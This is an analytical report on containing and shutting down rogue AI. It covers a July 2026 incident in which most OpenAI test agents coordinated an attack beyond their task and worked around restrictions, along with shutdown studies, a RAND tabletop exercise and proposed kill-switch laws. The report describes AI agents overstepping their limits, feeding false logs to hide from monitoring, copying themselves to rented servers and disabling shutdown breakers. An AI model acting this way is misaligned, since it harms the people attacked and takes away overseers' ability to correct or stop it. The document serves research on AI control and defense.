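Stopping the coordinators might have been more effective. All eleven agents that the investigators' AI classified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped by early July 12, and activity fell sharply. But many other agents stopped at the same time, so it's impossible to tell how much losing the coordinators mattered.

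The agents' cooperation gave defenders opportunities too. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorized messages on the shared server went through one part of it. Anyone with access to that part could read the agents' plans, and closing it would have cut most of the agents off from each other, at least until they found another channel. For most of the attack, agents had no way to verify who had written a message, yet they often obeyed when another agent told them to wait, so defenders could perhaps have posted an order to stop. This would have become harder from July 13, when agents began to add cryptographic signatures to some messages, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

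Unlike a worm, an agent can also refuse to take part, and a small minority did. Some read the message board, decided that the attack was unethical and left, and a few took steps to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it, even though agents recognized that it was outside their task.

Developers may be able to make models refuse more often. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models in the same test could be more than 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when run with the standing instructions and software used in its customer products. However, anyone who stole the weights could run the model without those instructions or that software.

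## Studies and exercises on shutting down a rogue AI

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because they ran on its own computers. If a rogue AI were running on machines its developer didn't control, governments might have to cut off networks, data centers or electricity. No government has had to do this, so the evidence consists of desk studies, a tabletop exercise and proposed laws, mostly from the United States.

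### Three last-resort options

Vermeer, writing for RAND, examined three ways to fight a rogue AI that had spread around the world: damaging its electronics with nuclear explosions in space, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs against it. He chose them because they might work worldwide and because the United States could conceivably carry them out alone and at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, although he thinks they would probably be critical to an overall strategy. His scenario is extreme because the AI has embedded itself in key systems and can survive without human maintenance, so his doubts about the three options don't apply directly to smaller outbreaks.

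A nuclear explosion in space creates an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer doubts that it would reliably destroy the computers running the AI, because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. The explosions might cut off the electricity and communications people needed to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer notes that if authorities knew which data centers the AI was using, they could cut the power there instead.

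The AI programs would come in two types. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would seek out and delete the rogue AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still speculative. People could give a hunter whole data centers to run on, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But to keep up with its target, the hunter might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too.

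Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly after containment, to remove what is left of the rogue AI, because they don't immediately cut it off from what it needs to run. This order also seems safer, since a hunter that misbehaved in an already isolated network could reach fewer systems.

### Shutting down the internet

The internet has no central off switch. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Twelve organizations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run the root servers, the top level of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses.

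Internet traffic is more concentrated than one would expect from the number of exchange points. By one estimate, 50 to 70% of all traffic in 2016 passed through data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Similarly, in simulations by Moore and colleagues, a few dozen carriers could filter most of a worm's paths. But large companies have built private links, including undersea cables, that bypass the exchange points. Satellites and connections within countries would also keep working.

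Even a partial shutdown could slow a large model's spread. If it left only 1% of a one-gigabit connection's capacity, copying the 1,000 gigabytes of weights in the earlier example would take more than nine days instead of about two hours. But short messages would still arrive almost instantly, so existing copies could continue to coordinate. A partial shutdown would therefore work better against an AI that was still spreading than against one that already had enough copies.

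Vermeer considers the root servers an easier target than the carriers or cables, because the three operators outside the United States are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. If the servers were shut down, most website lookups would probably fail after about a day. A capable AI could avoid lookups by storing the numerical addresses it needed, but hospitals and shops generally couldn't, so the shutdown might harm the public more than the AI.

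Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Defenders would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet. During the WannaCry attack, hospitals that had turned off their email couldn't receive central advice, and a worldwide shutdown would create the same problem on a far larger scale.

### Cutting the power to a data center

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut a rogue AI's electricity quickly enough, even in a single building. They considered an AI running on hardware that investigators can identify, and focused on a moderately dangerous one because officials might ignore legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency.

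In this example, a mid-sized firm licenses a developer's model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data center. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. The developer has no control over the adapted copy. The agent has created so many new credentials that nobody has a full list of the ones to cancel. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

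Colgan and colleagues describe six steps that people could take against such an agent, and cutting the power is the last:

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Developer or the firm using the model | The AI hides its activity |
| Voluntary disconnection | Developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies are running elsewhere |
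| Shutting down the data center | Its operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable |
| Forced network disconnection | Carriers and exchange points | One network path stays open |
| Disconnection from the grid | Utility or government | Backup power keeps the servers running |

Colgan and colleagues think that if private companies won't act, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts, which takes time. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Grid managers now count on data centers being able to do this. In October 2026, a US emergency order let an electricity distributor direct large customers to switch to backup power to prevent blackouts (Combs, 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Backup generators would also keep a rogue AI running after its grid supply was cut, at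 least until the fuel ran out.

Barnett and colleagues are more optimistic about the engineering and consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centers. The two assessments are compatible, because a cooperative operator can turn off its own servers and generators without a court order. Colgan and colleagues are mainly concerned with operators who won't cooperate or whom the AI has deceived. They also note that an AI could try to cause several of the failures in the table at once, so defenders shouldn't treat them as independent.

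In an emergency, Barnett and colleagues would first try to trace the hardware the AI is using, though they warn that this could be effectively impossible. To slow its spread, they would also use identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms, and campaigns urging people not to cooperate with it. They don't know whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely across personal computers.

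Their paper also grades 35 measures for halting dangerous AI development in less urgent conditions. Fifteen face no technological obstacle, but eight don't even have a working prototype. Those eight include controls on personal computers and gaming chips, where a rogue AI might well hide. Most of the halting plans that Barnett and colleagues compare rely on some measures that aren't ready.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

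RAND ran a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes the results. Each group of 11 to 14 people acted as senior US national security officials advising the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

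The exercise lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves, had spread through systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

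In the first turn, the players' advice depended largely on whom they suspected. They wanted to prepare for a wider military conflict if China had attacked, but to work quickly with China to lock down networks if a rogue AI had. They couldn't easily do both, so every group asked for faster ways to identify an attacker. That need proved realistic in July 2026, when Hugging Face and OpenAI took about a week to connect the break-in with OpenAI's agents.

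Some measures made sense whoever was behind the attack, so officials could start on them before agreeing on a culprit. The players mentioned strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

All four groups wanted to shut down the riskiest machines and leave the rest running. They didn't know which machines were riskiest, and they thought the government had little ability to turn them off. They also had no list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. An order to disconnect a whole sector, such as energy or health care, would be far too broad. Officials would need to know which pumps, substations or robots to turn off, who owned them and who the shutdown would harm.

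The players also realized they would need help from the companies that make and run these machines, including foreign ones. In one run, players pointed out that the AI might have compromised the telephone and data networks they would use to arrange this help. In two runs, they disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment people needed to end the crisis.

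A tabletop game can show which questions decision-makers ask and what they find missing, but not how fast a real AI would spread or whether a shutdown would stop it, because the organizers write those events into the story. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but the script had already put the AI everywhere by the second turn. Their lack of a shutdown list is better evidence because it reflects what they knew about the real government, though a secret plan could exist that none of them had heard of or could discuss. RAND hopes to run the exercise again with players who have some of the missing capabilities, which would better test whether those capabilities change decisions.

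### Circuit breakers and escalation

A shutdown plan also has to specify when a measure should begin and end. Gruetzemacher gives different answers for accidents and for adversaries, which are AIs that deliberately resist human control. In an accident, people lose control because AI systems interact too quickly or society has become too dependent on them.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic limits that companies and governments set in advance. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed safety limits. This approach relies on the trouble stopping once the systems are separated, so that people can fix the fault and restart soon afterward. He suggests restarting in a limited "safe mode" until engineers have checked that the problem is gone.

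An adversary may adapt to any response, so Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe measures, with higher officials approving each step. Authorities would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the AI could no longer act. If they could never be sure, they might have to leave some networks off indefinitely or replace the hardware.

He sorts the measures into three classes:

- Class 0 measures affect at most a single facility, such as one data center.
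- Class 1 measures restrict wider infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions, dividing networks or disabling robots.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as power and industrial production, and could harm billions of people.

Two matrices then describe the kind of incident. The matrix for adversaries combines entrenchment with the AI's capability, and the one for accidents combines entrenchment with speed and coupling. The table combines both matrices.

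| Type of incident | Low entrenchment | High entrenchment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capable adversary | It has just escaped and still depends on servers that people can identify | It is embedded in key systems and has prepared for a shutdown |
| Less capable adversary | It resists shutdown but is easy to contain | Many simple copies are spread across clouds and home devices |
| Fast, tightly coupled accident | A failure spreads faster than people can react | Systems reinforce one another across several kinds of infrastructure |
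| Slow, loosely coupled accident | Oversight weakens, but people can easily restore it | Over years, people lose the skills and institutions to take back control |

Coupling mainly determines how fast people have to respond, and entrenchment mainly determines how much disruption the response will cause. The circuit breaker is the better tool for a fast accident in a service that people can briefly do without. It is of little use when the problem develops slowly and the system is entrenched, because there may be no sudden event to trigger it.

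### A hospital example

Suppose 300 hospitals use AI agents to order medicines from suppliers that also use AI agents. A false report of a shortage makes some hospitals order extra. The suppliers' agents raise prices, other hospitals take the higher prices as a sign of scarcity, and total orders double every ten minutes. This is a fast accident, because nobody intended it and no agent is hiding anything.

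If the hospitals started using the agents last month, their pharmacists can still order by telephone. A circuit breaker that pauses automatic orders at four times the normal level would trip after 20 minutes. If a committee had to make the decision and needed an hour to meet, orders would have reached 64 times the normal level by then. Engineers could correct the false report and restart the agents that afternoon. Pausing the agents would be a Class 0 measure if one company could do it from one data center.

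If the hospitals have used the agents for ten years, the consequences of cutting the links between them are much worse, even if the number of links hasn't changed. The same circuit breaker could also stop the supply of medicines the hospitals need that night, and the pharmacists may not know the suppliers, stock levels or usual quantities. To make the breaker safe to use, the hospitals would have to print these lists regularly and practice ordering by hand, as the Norsk Hydro manager with the ring binder could do.

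Now suppose investigators discover that one agent invented the shortage to earn money, rented servers with the proceeds and copied itself there. The agent is now an adversary. If it has only just escaped and is using one identifiable data center, the operator might contain it with a Class 0 shutdown. If it has copies at several cloud companies, Class 1 measures may be necessary. In either case, restarting that afternoon would be a mistake because the agent could continue where it left off.

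In a real emergency, responders may not know whether they are facing an accident or an adversary. Gruetzemacher doesn't cover detection or verification, and he acknowledges that telling the two apart in practice needs more work. OpenAI's agents were hard to classify, since they coordinated spontaneously but also worked around restrictions. When the company rebuilt its shared server and resumed testing, much as one would reset a circuit breaker, an agent was back on the internet within a day. When responders are unsure, it is probably safer to treat the system as an adversary and delay the restart, provided people can manage without it.

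### Proposed shutdown powers

On July 23, 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Homeland security officials could order a company to shut down a model that put human life or the economy at risk.

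Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" covers a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. This definition is so broad that a coding agent might qualify by deleting an important database, even if its operator could stop it at once.

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report for the safety organization Apollo Research, would call such a minor case a "deviation". It reserves "loss of control" for events severe and persistent enough to reach the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level emergencies. Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will lead people to raise false alarms over small incidents and then dismiss the larger danger. A law could use a similar threshold for emergency orders while still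 requiring companies to report smaller incidents. But an outbreak may be small when it is easiest to stop, so officials would need to consider the damage it was likely to cause as well as the damage so far.

Two more proposals followed in November. California's governor published recommendations that include authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and three members of Congress outlined a SAFE AI Act with emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Neither was law by November 23, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post on risk management. The post criticizes both proposals for not specifying what evidence would justify an order. It also advises companies to record how they can disable each important AI system, who can do it, how long it takes and what else would stop working, and then to test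 the procedure.

Colgan and colleagues make a related criticism of current proposals. They think the proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by requiring developers to keep a working off switch. But that switch wouldn't reach a copy on somebody else's servers, such as the adapted agent in Colgan and colleagues' example. An order to the developer would then accomplish very little, and officials would still need to reach the operator of the data center running the copy.

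### Does preparation make a shutdown less harmful?

Vermeer, Smith and colleagues, Gruetzemacher, and Stix and colleagues all recommend planning before a crisis. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent recommendations would be, because their work overlaps. Vermeer helped write the Robot Insurgency report, and Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and built on it. None of them measured how much harm a plan would prevent. Incidents in which people had to work without computers provide better evidence. Manual skills helped Ukraine's power crews. The NHS had a plan when the WannaCry attack happened, but it had not been tested and did little to help.

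Gruetzemacher recommends securing supplies of food, medicine and electricity, so that a shutdown does less harm and leaders are more willing to order one. He thinks this could also deter an AI considering a takeover, because the threat of a shutdown would be more credible. Deterrence is the less certain benefit, because it assumes that the AI would weigh the risks and hold back. Gruetzemacher himself points out that an AI expecting to be replaced soon might take a large gamble anyway.

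Preparation that lowers the cost of a shutdown may also lead leaders to order more of them. Suppose a rogue AI would cause $100 billion in damage, and a shutdown would prevent all of it but cost $20 billion. Ordering the shutdown is worthwhile on average if the alarm has more than a 20% chance of being real. If preparation halves the cost to $10 billion, the threshold falls to 10%.

Suppose officials receive two alarms that each have a 25% chance of being real and ten that each have a 15% chance. Without preparation, they act on the first two and spend $40 billion. With preparation, they act on all twelve and spend $120 billion, and about ten of the shutdowns turn out to be unnecessary. Acting on the ten extra alarms is still worth the money, because it costs $100 billion and prevents an average of $150 billion in damage. But most of the shutdowns would seem pointless to the public, who might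 demand an end to them before a real alarm came.

False alarms are an even bigger problem for automatic systems. If a detector checks a data center once a minute and is wrong once in a million checks, it causes a needless shutdown about every two years. With 1,000 data centers, there would be more than one needless shutdown a day. A company can tolerate that if each shutdown interrupts one test for an hour, but nobody could accept it for a national power grid, and Gruetzemacher agrees that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures. He also wants a circuit breaker to disconnect its system by default if the breaker is compromised. This stops an AI from disabling the breaker to keep itself running, but a fault in the breaker or an attack on it could then shut down a healthy service.

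Preparing for a shutdown doesn't remove the risk of abuse, and may increase it. In two runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise, participants raised civil rights and security concerns about putting shutdown switches into many connected products. A switch meant for dangerous robots could also shut off a protester's phone or a newspaper's servers if the law and the technology allowed it. Officials with the power to stop any model that puts "the economy" at risk might be tempted to threaten a company for other reasons.

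Printed order lists, spare medicines and practice with manual controls make a shutdown less harmful without giving anyone new power over other people's computers. An inventory of data centers and their emergency contacts gives officials somewhat more power, and a remote switch in every device gives them a great deal. Governments could therefore start with the first group, which would also help during ordinary cyberattacks and power cuts.

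A time limit on shutdown orders would be a safeguard better suited to accidents than to adversaries. A law might let officials disconnect a data center for 48 hours and require a judge to approve any extension. Engineers can often fix an accident within two days, but an adversary could wait for the order to expire, and investigators might need months to show that no copies were left. The judge would then have to decide whether to extend the shutdown without proof that the AI was still there, and the officials asking for the extension might be the only people with access to the evidence.

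## Whether AI development should be timed to how connected the world is

Printing order lists and practicing with manual controls take time, and automation advances in the meantime. If a rogue AI would do more harm in a more automated world, developers might do better to build advanced AI soon. If defenses are improving faster than dependence on machines is growing, they might do better to wait. Governments could also allow each more capable system only once defenders have passed agreed tests, whatever the date.

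Nobody seems to have published a complete argument for building AI sooner because the world will be more automated later. The closest is *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on José Luis Ricón's blog Nintil. He writes that a very capable AI sent back to 17th-century London could be severely constrained. He ties the risk to AI combined with "increasingly connected societies", where people can rent computing power fairly anonymously and often deal with one another through screens. Ricón draws no conclusion about timing, so the cases below combine what he and others have written about robots, computing power, resilience and the pace of development.

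### The case for building sooner

An AI can misuse only the machines that exist. According to a paper for RAND, highly mobile, dexterous robots controlled by a human-level AI could create significant systemic vulnerabilities. The world has about 5 million industrial robots today. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, the United States alone is limited to 80 million robots in 2032, according to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong. An AI that escaped before those robots existed would need far more human help, probably from the tens of millions of people whom Cotra and Lee discussed.

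Building sooner could also mean building while dangerous models still need a data center. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists ways a pause could backfire. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where nobody can govern them. The large cloud companies would then no longer be a useful control point.

People may also learn more from an early system than from years of preparing for one. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after a very capable AI is built, because researchers can then test the real system. In several of his scenarios, the best course is to speed up development and then pause before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives this some support, because it exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring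 while the agents were still on computers the company could switch off.

However, Bostrom's main reason for hurrying is that many people alive now will die of diseases that advanced AI might cure, which has nothing to do with connectivity. His models count only the interests of people alive now, so someone who also counts future generations could accept a much longer delay.

### The case for building later

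Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defenses can improve along with AI. He was responding to an AI Futures Project scenario in which a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same.

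He expects software security to favor defenders in the long run, because developers with good AI tools could find flaws before releasing a program, leaving none for a worm like Code-Red to exploit. He makes a similar argument about engineered diseases. Better air filtering might cut transmission to a quarter, immediate warnings to infected people might cut it to a third of that, and stronger immune systems might reduce it by a further third. Together these measures would reduce transmission 18-fold, which he thinks would be enough to stop any existing airborne disease from spreading.

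Buterin concludes that superintelligent AI would be less risky if it arrived in 10 years rather than three, and less risky still in 30. He would rather "armor the sheep", by making people and their systems harder to attack, than rely on a central defense system, which a powerful AI could take over and use for its own attack. But local protection has to reach a great many owners, and the Conficker worm survived for years on computers whose owners did nothing.

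Ricón also wants to make society more resilient through better biosecurity and cybersecurity, and through coordination among the owners of large data centers. He suspects this may be easier than alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. One of his reviewers, Ivan Vendrov, compared this to making highways safe for self-driving cars by building taller barriers. Ricón agrees that it is normally easier to make one machine safe than to adapt the world to it, but replies that somebody may build a harmful AI anyway, and that even an obedient AI could let a small group impose its will on a fragile world.

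Critics of hardening doubt that it would work or could be finished in time. Humans built the Stuxnet worm, and it crossed an air gap, so a more capable AI might cross one too. Strengthening power stations, water systems and hospitals could take years, while AI might become much more dangerous within months. Governments would also have to pay for protection against a threat that many officials don't yet take seriously. And an AI that invented a new kind of weapon could get around defenses designed for the old ones.

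Buterin accepts that some of his countermeasures look unrealistic on a short timeline, but he replies that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors and air filters. This reply holds only if the defenders' AI is nearly as good as the attacker's, and he considers defense unrealistic where one actor gets very far ahead. His argument therefore supports a delay only if people use it to strengthen defenses, because otherwise the delay would just give entrenchment time to grow.

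Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a related aim behind *AI 2040*, to slow superintelligence down so that the world is ready for it. In the scenario, the United States and China delay it from 2030 to 2040. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox say the extra decade is for solving alignment, sharing the benefits of AI and preventing a concentration of power. Those goals could justify a delay even if containment became harder.

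### Tying each step to readiness

The most ambitious option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a cap on risk. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each AI company poses to humanity, and the government might require that risk to stay below 1% a month. The rule sets no date, so a company with strong evidence of safety could continue at once, while another might have to wait for years.

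In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes having AI models read a company's code, research notes and records of training runs, then forecast the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months. A high forecast could trigger regulation before a dangerous ability appeared in tests.

Both proposals focus on AI companies, but a readiness test for containment would also have to cover the companies and services that would respond to an escape. For example, a cloud company might have to find and stop every copy of a harmless test model within an hour, and a power company might have to run for a week without its control computers. Governments could also check the emergency supplies of food and medicine that Gruetzemacher recommends. These tests would be easier to score than a monthly probability of human extinction. The AI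 Futures Project acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and that a hostile government could use the assessment system to punish a company it disliked.

A readiness rule may also conflict with a promise to limit the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studied a government that promises both a monthly risk cap and a delay of no more than a year. In his example, development takes 18 months at full speed, so the deadline is 30 months. Safety research has to cut the final model's danger by a factor of about 57, which would take about 17 months if a company devoted all its computing power to it. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take over 34 months even with all that computing power, and no rule could keep both promises.

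Gan took the main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so his example can't show how dangerous AI is. It does show that a government should decide in advance which promise it would break. If it kept to the deadline, development could resume before anyone was ready.

### When waiting reduces the harm

Whether waiting makes a rogue AI less harmful depends on whether defenses improve faster than entrenchment grows. Suppose an escape today would cause $100 billion of harm, including the disruption from shutting the AI down. Each year, entrenchment raises this harm by a share g, and better defenses then remove a share d of it. After t years, the harm in billions of dollars is

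H(t) = 100 × [(1 + g)(1 − d)]^t.

Waiting reduces the harm if d is greater than g/(1 + g). If entrenchment adds 20% a year, defenses have to remove at least 16.7% a year to offset it. The table shows results for rates above and below 16.7%.

| Time until the escape | Defenses remove 30% a year | Defenses remove 10% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 year | $84 billion | $108 billion |
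| 2 years | $71 billion | $117 billion |
| 5 years | $42 billion | $147 billion |

A five-year delay cuts the harm by more than half if defensive progress is strong, but raises it by almost half if progress is weak. A readiness rule would also work poorly in the weak case, because the drills would become harder to pass every year, and a country that wasn't ready now would be even less ready later.

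The rates may also change. If defenders make the easiest repairs first, they might remove 30% a year for two years and 10% a year after that. The harm would fall to $71 billion after two years and then rise, passing $100 billion in the seventh year, so the best delay would be two years. Bostrom describes a similar result by Binder, who weighed AI risk against other dangers that build up during a delay. In Binder's model, the best time to launch is when the yearly rate of safety improvement equals the yearly risk from those other dangers.

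Nobody has measured g or d, and rough substitutes for g give very different answers. The number of industrial robots rose 9% in 2025. If entrenchment grew at that rate, defenses would need to remove about 8% of the harm each year. Spending on cloud infrastructure has grown about 35% a year since 2023, and at that rate defenses would need to remove 26%. Neither figure measures how badly people would cope without the machines, and the decline of old infections like Conficker is also a poor measure of d.

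Expected harm also depends on how likely an escape is. In the weak case, the harm from an escape grows 8% a year, but waiting would still reduce the expected harm if alignment research cut the chance of an escape by more than about 7.4% a year. Someone who expects rapid progress in alignment can therefore favor waiting while agreeing that the world is becoming more fragile.

### Whether the date would change much

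The timing of AI development probably matters more because of growing automation than because of growing connection. The objection that the world is already too connected for a few years to make much difference is largely right about the spread of software, since Code-Red and NotPetya were already too fast for defenders. It is less convincing about physical work, because staff at Ukraine's power companies and Norsk Hydro could still do much of it by hand after cyberattacks. Companies could lose much of this ability over the next decade, or keep it through practice.

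A stronger objection to building advanced AI sooner is that it would speed up automation, so the world might not stay less automated for long. In *AI 2040*, governments limit the growth of robot and computing production to fourfold a year, and US output still grows by more than 80% in 2033. If entrenchment also quadrupled every year, defenses would have to remove 75% of the harm each year to keep it from growing.

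Supporters of an early date can reply that developers don't have to deploy a system as soon as they build it. Bostrom's pause before deployment would let researchers study the system first, and governments could limit robots separately. But developers would have to maintain the pause despite commercial pressure, and the LessWrong reviewer expects the robot limit to be the hardest part of the *AI 2040* agreement to negotiate. China and the United States would disagree about how to divide the permits and even what counts as a robot.

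### Delay and overhangs

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that a pause can also build up an overhang, a stock of computing power or methods that makes AI advance much faster once the pause ends. Under the *AI 2040* plan, countries pause improvements in AI software around 2030 but keep building chips. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040.

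Davidson worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, producing better systems ever faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes this process about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the agreement broke down in 2033, and could take less than a day if it broke down in 2040. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed about a week just to connect a break-in with the agents responsible, so a response that slow might come after the explosion was over.

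Under the plan, each country could destroy the other's data centers if the other cheated. The United States would put nearly all of its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Davidson points out that each side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheater could quickly rebuild. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. He doubts that leaders would order such an attack, especially since the victim of the cheating would lose its own data centers too. Entrenchment could therefore make leaders unwilling to use the plan's main safeguard.

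The LessWrong reviewer questions whether speed is the main danger. The reviewer argues that researchers will probably understand alignment better in 2033 than in 2030, that this might matter more than a faster explosion, and that neither people nor AI systems have to go at full speed. This reply is reasonable if the extra knowledge is enough to make the systems safe. If it isn't, people would have much less time to notice and correct a mistake.

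Davidson would instead pause hardware growth first and slowly improve the software. He thinks countries could add chips later if they needed them, but would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. But better software is easier to steal than a data center, and the resulting AI may be harder to understand. He isn't sure which approach is safer. Limiting hardware has a clear advantage for containment, though, because a rogue AI would have fewer places to run and there would be less hardware to switch off.

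### Rivals who may not wait

A country or company that waits may lose its lead. Gan describes the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) presents a model in which a follower overtakes a leader that pauses alone after about 12 months, but a 12-month catch-up time is one of the model's targets, so the result doesn't independently confirm the estimate.

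A one-year delay could still be valuable. In one version of Gan's example, a company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, even though safety research is only 69% as productive as in his main case. But the company's customers get no service for 30 months, which few companies would accept unless a government forced them and their competitors to.

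The AI Futures Project adds that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. A longer delay would require rivals to agree. Buterin suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware, but he expects military organizations to push hard for exemptions. A secret project might also ignore the treaty. In a discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter who defends the plan replies that breakthroughs that greatly reduce the computing power AI needs have been rare. That makes a secret shortcut less likely, but AI researchers would have more help from AI during the delay than they have ever had.

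Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools that would make a slowdown possible. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds that the risks of automating AI research are still poorly understood but that some preparation is warranted. Preparing doesn't require agreement on when to slow down, and it would leave less to arrange in a crisis.

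### Project Glasswing and the time left

Anthropic has already tried giving defenders a head start. In April 2026, it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organizations use the model to secure their software. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

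That month, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The head start may have been less useful than it sounds, because a working attack helps defenders decide which known flaws to fix first but doesn't help them repair flaws that nobody has found.

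The selected organizations had between six and ten weeks before the general release. Hospitals had about as long to install Microsoft's patch before WannaCry, and many hadn't done so. A staged release probably works best for companies that can repair a widely used product centrally. A hospital with an old scanner would need more time and money, and perhaps a new scanner.

There may be little time left before very capable AI arrives. The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its forecasters expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one company's research, which is a narrow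 basis for a forecast about the whole field.

If they are right, defenders have about a year. Even in the example with strong defensive progress, one year reduces the harm only from $100 billion to $84 billion. Companies could use that year to prepare for a shutdown, but they could hardly replace all the old equipment in hospitals and power stations.
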